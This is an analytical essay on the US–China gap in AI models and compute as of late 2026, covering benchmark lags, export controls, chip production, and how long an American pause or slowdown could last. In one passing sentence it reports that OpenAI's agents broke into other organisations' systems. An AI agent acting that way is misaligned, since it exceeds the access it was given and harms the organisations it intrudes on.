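On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" for the first time.

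scaling01 replied that Moonshot's results could not support such a broad conclusion. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. None tested hacking or work with very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Independent indexes disagreed as well. K3 came third in the world on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which by scaling01's calculation put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Epoch estimate rested on a preliminary score, but Epoch's later score left K3 between the same two American models. If the trends on each index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would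 never catch up on Epoch's.

Much of the disagreement between the indexes comes from how they weight different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 therefore treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's for general ability. That is reasonable for most purposes, but the argument about pausing mainly concerns AI that improves AI, and coding is a large part of that work. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and faster kernels make research experiments cheaper. The lead that matters for this argument could be shorter than Epoch's index implies if automating AI research depends mostly on coding, or longer if it depends more on deep reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

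### Hacking ability

A week after the announcement, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its results were much less favorable to K3 than Moonshot's. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none.

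The comparison has limits. TechInformed reports that the agencies tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can make them do. This is appropriate for a comparison between countries, since a government would presumably have access to the unrestricted versions. A more serious limit is that the agencies ran only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was very uncertain.

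A model that scores less than half as high may be only months behind. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and which scored even lower than K3 on ExploitBench. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI concluded that it was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. But American models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so a lag of a few months meant a very large difference in what the models could do.

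The cyber lag has stayed at roughly that length. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of only cyber tests. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in judging from photographs how people were assembling IKEA furniture, so the longer estimates are not limited to hacking.

### The position in December 2026

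Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available on 23 October 2026. Willison reported that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. By that measure China had the second-best model in the world. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models by then, including Claude Fable 5.2.

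K3.1 Pro also did less well in ordinary use. The Agent Arena ranking is based on signs of success or failure, such as complaints, corrections and commands that did not run, in more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave the model long tasks. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Several of the models above it may come from the same few American companies, so its rank does not show how many months behind it is. The rank does suggest that K3.1 Pro's second place at launch overstated its practical ability.

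The most recent estimate of the gap in months comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, because the tests in its Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight Chinese model, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, which puts the Chinese model about three months behind.

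Raschka measures a model's lag at release on the day its weights become public. For K3.1 Pro that was 4 November, when it was 64 days behind. But customers had been able to use it since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. Within six weeks of that earlier date, the lag had grown to three months, although the Chinese model had not changed.

The Progress Index seems to put Moonshot's models closer to American ones than Epoch's index does. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. If that was on 27 July, as Moonshot had planned, K3 matched a level American models reached on 23 April. On Epoch's index, K3 matches a level they reached between 5 February and 5 March, seven to eleven weeks earlier. If the same difference applies to K3.1 Pro, it was about five months behind on Epoch's index in early December.

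K3.1 Pro may not be the best Chinese model, since Raschka covers only models with public weights. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, whose weights are private, and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's claims about their own models were more favorable than independent test results, so Alibaba's claim is weak evidence that China has caught up. But as more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, comparisons of open and closed models will measure the gap between the countries less accurately.

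### Unreleased models and the wait for the next step

All of these estimates compare released models, but companies use their own models before releasing them. The lag between the best models inside each country's companies is roughly the public lag, plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies hold theirs back. If the public lag is five months, and American companies wait two months while Chinese companies wait one, the lag between internal models is about six months.

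American companies can have a model for months before the public gets one as capable. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, and only in June released Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable, to the public. The wait was unusually long because Mythos Preview's skill at hacking gave Anthropic special reason for caution. Chinese companies also finish models before releasing them. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag, which may be closer to the usual difference between American and Chinese waits.

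Holding back a model does not always lengthen the backward-looking lag. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so counting Mythos from February instead of April would not have changed the date of the American model that K3 matched. It would have raised the American frontier and so increased the distance Chinese developers still had to cover.

Test scores also don't measure how efficiently a model works. scaling01 thinks this makes Chinese models look better than they are, because K3 is very large and uses more reasoning than American models. But CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks it compared. A country also needs enough compute to run many copies of a model, which no benchmark measures.

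Cyber tests of the newest Kimi model may make China look weaker than it is. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. A low score would then partly reflect that decision, and Moonshot may have kept a more dangerous version.

For a pause, the more important number is how long China will need to match the current American frontier. The age of the American capability it has already matched is only a substitute. The two are equal if both countries keep advancing along the same path at the same speed. They differ if progress speeds up, if the next step is unusually hard, or if following is easier than leading. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that K3 matched American capability from about five months earlier. But the trend for Chinese models suggested that they would not reach Mythos Preview's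 level until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Using the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, scaling01 expected a wait of a little under nine months.

K3.1 Pro appears to have arrived sooner than that. It scores higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equal to Mythos Preview. If that is right, a Chinese company matched Mythos about six and a half months after its announcement. But the comparison mixes two indexes, and K3.1 Pro did well on the more favorable one, so the forecast may still be right on Epoch's scale. Even so, the wait was probably longer than the three months Raschka's figure might suggest.

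As of early December 2026, publicly released Chinese models are plausibly three to eight months behind American ones, with about five months as the best single guess. The low end is Raschka's measurement, which fits best if coding and agent tasks matter most. The high end is CAISI's estimate from the spring, which fits best if private tests are a better guide to real ability. Relying only on private tests could justify a somewhat higher estimate. Counting unreleased models would probably add a month or two to the American lead.

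## How large is the American lead in computing power, and will it last?

The United States leads China by far more in compute than in models. Chinese developers match American models within months, but China has only about a seventh as much AI compute on its territory, and its factories make new chips far more slowly than America's suppliers do. If the United States paused, this shortage would limit how fast Chinese developers could match and then surpass existing American models. But if the shortage ended in 2028, it would offer little protection during a five-year pause.

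### Counting each country's chips

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the conversion, which divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it is a better guide to training than to inference (running a finished model).

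A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or all the chips its companies can use, including those they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to count by location. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

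For access, the best breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, which added up every channel through which Chinese companies get chips:

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
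| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total was about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, produced nearly the same figure.

The rented share of China's compute is the least certain. Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they do not appear to tell the American government either. Estimates of the chips inside China agree fairly well. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about two million, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips.

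The figure for Chinese-made chips overstates what China could have made alone. More than half of it comes from one Huawei model, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found processors made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought TSMC's wafers through a shell company.

A national total also shows little about how much computing power a single project could use. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. China's 2.8 million were spread among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many smaller companies, so probably none of them had as many as OpenAI. But if Beijing had pooled most of the country's chips, one Chinese project could have matched OpenAI. Beijing would have had to combine several incompatible kinds of chip and take many of them away from paying customers.

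### One large data centre in each country

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch used satellite images to see which buildings were running and estimated their power supply from the cooling equipment. It then combined these findings with company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips probably installed there.

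Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. Horinger therefore has 7% of Colossus 2's compute, but about 18% of its power and cost. Colossus 2 has two and a half times as much compute per dollar and per megawatt. Epoch expects both sites to grow by well over half, Colossus 2 by early 2027 and Horinger by early 2028, which would leave the ratio of their compute almost unchanged.

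### What holds the gap open

China is further behind the US in chip production than in its stock of chips, because much of that stock is imported. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for the AI competition, cites a projection that Huawei's total computing output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, but Epoch's own model supports the 2026 figure. It puts Huawei's output that year at 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

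Nvidia also accounts for only part of American supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year.

The gap exists partly because China lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and export restrictions keep it from selling them to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use an older kind of machine and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines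 in quantity until after 2030.

Low yield, the share of chips that work, then reduces output. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, a simple model of the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × chip area)

Large chips therefore have the lowest yields, and AI chips are very large. In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 AI chip would yield about 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre pieces in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, about 35%. Epoch thinks Huawei made the pieces smaller for this reason. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100.

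In the short run, the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on this memory took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce their own. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026, about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 will use a slower type, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks.

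Epoch also calculated what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei would have and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand. But its newer chips should then get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so it would still produce about 100 times as much in total. More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up, because its processors would still be falling further behind.

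Export controls restrict China's access to chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not easily match American purchases even without the controls.

### American policy in December 2026

The gap would close fastest if Washington let Nvidia sell to China. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to oppose sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. He argued in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that supplying China's data centres would give the country "breathing room" to fix its own chip production. A month later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced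 Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume that they will refuse licences for certain advanced chips and instead judge each application separately.

The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to users in the United States. Sales must not divert production capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese orders for the H200 were still in "regulatory limbo" in spring 2026.

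The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those chips alone would exceed ChinaTalk's entire count. Nvidia still cannot legally sell its most capable chips in China.

American law long restricted the sale of chips to China but not remote use of them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but Chinese companies could still rent them. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of communication delays. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training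 their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department moved against this practice on 16 November with a rule requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

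If the rule ended all Chinese renting, China would lose more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted. Some customers will probably get licences or find ways around it, but the rule already seems to be having an effect. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. As of early December 2026, American policy is looser on direct sales and much stricter on rentals than it was a year earlier.

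Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, just above Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates may differ by less than this, because older chips would provide less compute for the same power and Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025.

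Smuggled memory would help Huawei less than smuggled chips help Chinese AI developers. Epoch considers it implausible that Huawei would obtain ten times as much foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, but even then its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Electricity and inference

China's main advantage is electricity. Chhabra told the senators that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, against about 15% on American regional grids. Cheap, plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's efficiency, a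 gigawatt would run about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 had in August 2026. Electricity cannot make up for chips China lacks, but a power shortage in the United States could leave some American chips idle, narrowing the gap in usable compute.

Huawei is also less far behind in inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. The version of the Ascend 950 with high-bandwidth memory reads its memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300 and, by Epoch's guess, costs about half as much. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that Western hardware still did most of DeepSeek's inference. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic the Ascend chips handle, so it is unclear how much this has changed.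 Huawei chips that serve customers can free Nvidia chips for training and research.

Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, software is becoming less of an obstacle, but chips are still in short supply.

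A war over Taiwan could change the balance more suddenly than any of these trends, because TSMC makes most of America's AI chips there. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate is for the whole economy, however, and the United States could still lose more of its supply of new AI chips than China.

### Would a pause give China time to build its own chips?

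An opponent of pausing can argue that America's compute advantage is temporary and that a pause would waste it. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which would give it denser chips without the chipmaking machines it cannot buy. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. Each year of a pause would bring China closer to making its own chips in large numbers.

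Whether the American lead would outlast a pause depends heavily on how long the pause is. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If the United States has 72% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and gets the same share of Nvidia's 23 million for 2026, it will have about 31 million, not counting Google's new chips. Huawei's 2030 output would equal about 40% to 60% of that total. A pause of a year or two would end long before Chinese production reached that level, but one lasting into the 2030s might not.

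A pause on developing more capable models also would not have to stop Nvidia from making chips or the US government from restricting exports. American companies could keep installing chips and use them to serve customers until research resumed. If Nvidia kept its production at the 2028 level for two years, it would still make about seven times as much compute in 2030 as Huawei would in Epoch's optimistic scenario.

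A pause might put more pressure on the export controls, though. If American developers bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to seek customers in China, and it could more easily show that exports weren't depriving American buyers of chips. The January rule partly guards against this by reducing the quantity Nvidia may send to China if its American sales of the same product fall. But Washington can change the rule, and might offer to do so in negotiations with Beijing.

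Some critics think the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Epoch partly supports this view, arguing that the controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and that their complaints and fixes help Huawei improve its software. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in semiconductors years before the controls began. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, relaxing the controls would give China more compute now without making it any more dependent later.

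If the United States paused, however, China could overtake it with less compute, as long as it had enough to keep improving its own models. The compute shortage would slow China down, by an amount that depends on how compute turns into research progress, but export controls cannot make an indefinite unilateral pause safe.

### Could any other country reach the frontier?

Only China looks able to take the lead soon if the United States pauses AI development. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working on frontier AI.

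About 18% of AI compute is located outside the United States and China, according to Epoch, which is more than is located in China. But it is spread across many countries, and American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, so a host government may control little of the compute on its territory. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make essential machines, chips and memory. Their companies could make an American pause harder to maintain by supplying a new competitor, but none of the three countries has a leading AI developer. For now, a new competitor would have to buy most of its chips from American companies, often under American licences, or from Huawei, which cannot make enough to meet demand in China.

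## How long could the United States pause or slow down before losing its lead?

On the best current estimate of the lead, a full American stop would use it up in about five months if China kept its present speed. One formula gives the answer for other leads and speeds:

remaining lead = L + T × (u − c)

Here L is the lead at the start of the slowdown and T is the length of the slowdown, both in months. The American speed u and the Chinese speed c are multiples of the American frontier's pace before the slowdown, so u = 0 if the United States stops completely, and c = 1 if China advances as fast as the United States used to. If c is greater than u, the lead runs out after L ÷ (c − u) months.

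The table applies this to four starting leads. Seven months is Epoch AI's average since 2023, four and 14 months are the ends of its range, and five months is the best single guess for early December 2026.

| Starting lead | Full stop, China at normal speed (u = 0, c = 1) | Full stop, China at half speed (u = 0, c = 0.5) | United States at 80% speed, China at normal speed (u = 0.8, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
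| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 70 months |

The times in the last column are the least reliable, because they depend on a small difference between two speeds. A seven-month lead lasts 35 months if c = 1, but 23 months if c = 1.1 and 70 months if c = 0.9. Nobody can measure Chinese progress that accurately. If the United States stopped completely, the same errors would change the time by less than a month.

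If China keeps its normal speed, the United States can delay its own progress by a total of L months before China catches up, however it spreads the delay. At 80% speed, the United States falls a fifth of a month behind its old schedule every month, so after 35 months it is seven months behind, the same delay as from a seven-month stop. It can delay longer only if China also slows down, so that c is below 1. At c = 0.5, for example, the United States could run at half speed indefinitely and keep its whole lead.

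### When either country speeds up

If Chinese progress sped up to c = 1.5, a seven-month lead would last less than five months if the United States stopped completely. With the United States at 80% speed, it would last 10 months, compared with 35 at c = 1. If AI's help with research instead doubled China's speed every six months, starting from c = 1, a paused United States would lose a four-month lead in 3.3 months, a seven-month lead in 5.1 months and a 14-month lead in 8.3 months. This acceleration cuts the most time from the longest lead because China has longer to speed up.

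Faster American progress would let the United States slow down more without losing its lead. If all American developers could match METR's central estimate for Anthropic (u = 2) while China stayed at c = 1, they could halve their speed and keep their lead. They could slow down by only 23% at METR's low figure of 1.3, and by about two-thirds at its high figure of 3.

But Chinese developers seem to have sped up too. If the American frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025 and China had not, a six-month lag would have grown to about ten months by December 2026. The measured lag is about five months. This comparison is inexact, because METR studied one company's internal progress, whereas the lag compares released models.

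The formula treats both countries' speeds as constant, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A 35-month slowdown starting in January 2027 would end in late 2029, and neither country's speed is likely to stay the same for that long.

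### Could the American compute advantage pay for a slowdown?

In an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years, compared with only a few months in research. He puts the national compute advantage at 9 to 1. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at roughly 7 to 1. It falls to about 5 to 1 if China's total includes the chips that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

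Research speed depends more directly on how much compute each company has. Parrack gives a leading American company about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A common way to express this is:

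speed ratio = (compute ratio)^a

Parrack's figures imply that the exponent a is about 0.51, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a similar exponent, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, 3.5 times as much compute would make research 1.76 times as fast if labour were equal. The advantage should grow as AI takes over more of the research, because AI labour also runs on compute. If compute supplied all the labour, the exponents would add up to 1 and the American company would work 3.5 times as fast. Parrack's 1.9 is therefore a fairly cautious estimate.

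Whatever the exponent, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese competitor can match it using 29% of its own compute. The exponent determines how much the American company would have to slow down to do so. At Parrack's figure for the exponent, it would run at 53% of full speed, and each year at that speed would delay American progress by 5.7 months without shrinking the lead. If it used twice as much compute for research as its Chinese competitor, it would run at about 75% of full speed and still extend its lead by more than two and a half months a year.

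Those results assume that Chinese research would otherwise run at 53% of American speed, in which case the American lead should have been growing by nearly six months a year. It has not, and Chinese models' lag at release shrank slightly in the first half of 2026. Parrack's estimate may still be right, because it compares companies with equally capable models. A company that is behind can copy much of what the leader has done, which is easier than discovering it. Chinese developers might therefore catch up with a paused United States at close to normal speed, then slow down once they had nothing left to copy. In that case, America's compute advantage would limit how far China could pull ahead more than it would delay China in catching up.

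A compute advantage can also be seen as a fixed head start. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one or two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute is the main bottleneck in AI research, and ties the pace of progress to how fast compute grows. On that assumption, a country with more chips is ahead, but its lead grows only if its chip supply also grows faster. America's supply is probably growing faster, given how few chips Huawei can make. But the measured lead is much shorter than one or two years, which again suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference by copying.

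Compute also has value outside research. Parrack points out that even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. If four American companies each separately matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

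Parrack also questions whether a slower pace would delay progress much at all. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, partly because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. The time saved could offset part of a modest slowdown, but saving weeks cannot make up for a year's pause.

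### Three objections to the compute argument

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. On the spring 2026 figures, Chinese companies together had about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If both used the same share of their compute for research, a pooled Chinese project would work about 1.3 times as fast as OpenAI. It would erase a seven-month lead in about two years even if OpenAI never slowed down, and in nine months if OpenAI worked at half speed.

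This is a serious objection to relying on the 3.5-fold advantage, if Beijing could overcome the practical obstacles to pooling China's compute. The United States could respond by pooling its own. With a national compute advantage of 5 or 9 to 1, a pooled American project would work two to three times as fast as a pooled Chinese one. But American companies would probably need government help to combine their research, since competition law restricts what they can agree among themselves.

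A failure of export controls would do more lasting damage. Astral Codex Ten cites projections of the compute each country would add in 2026, made by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio could fall to about 1.7. If total chip stocks reached that ratio, the United States would need nearly 60% of its compute to match Chinese research, instead of 11% at Parrack's ratio. The compute argument for slowing down therefore depends on keeping the controls.

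By comparison, ordinary safety rules would barely slow the United States down. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training. With Parrack's exponent, losing 2% of compute slows research by about 1%. If China kept its normal speed, the United States would take about 58 years to lose a seven-month lead at that rate.

Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lead in early December range from three to eight months, so the government could plan to use five months of it when it had only three. If US research ran 1.9 times as fast as China's, the United States could return to full speed and make up the two-month deficit in a little over four months. But that speed advantage assumes that both countries have equally capable models. The country that was behind would have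 weaker models, and if AI were doing most of the research by then, the deficit might grow.

The United States could also lose its lead through theft. Parrack thinks frontier companies are not on course to withstand an attack by a state, and cites a 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation, in support. He argues that slowing down would give them time to improve their security. If they used the time that way, a slowdown could protect more of the lead than it gave up.

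### How much delay would current proposals produce?

The AI Futures Project has modelled several ways to slow American development. One is the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

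annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule could work. A developer would regularly save a version of the model during training and send an auditor a digital fingerprint of it. The wait would start on that date, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. Training would continue in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, researchers would go on finding better methods without applying them, and the next model could be a larger jump.

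Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would postpone the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

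*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that making researchers wait 60 days before using each new AI model would delay superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each AI model helps to build the next, so the lost time accumulates. It is still short because researchers can keep using the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

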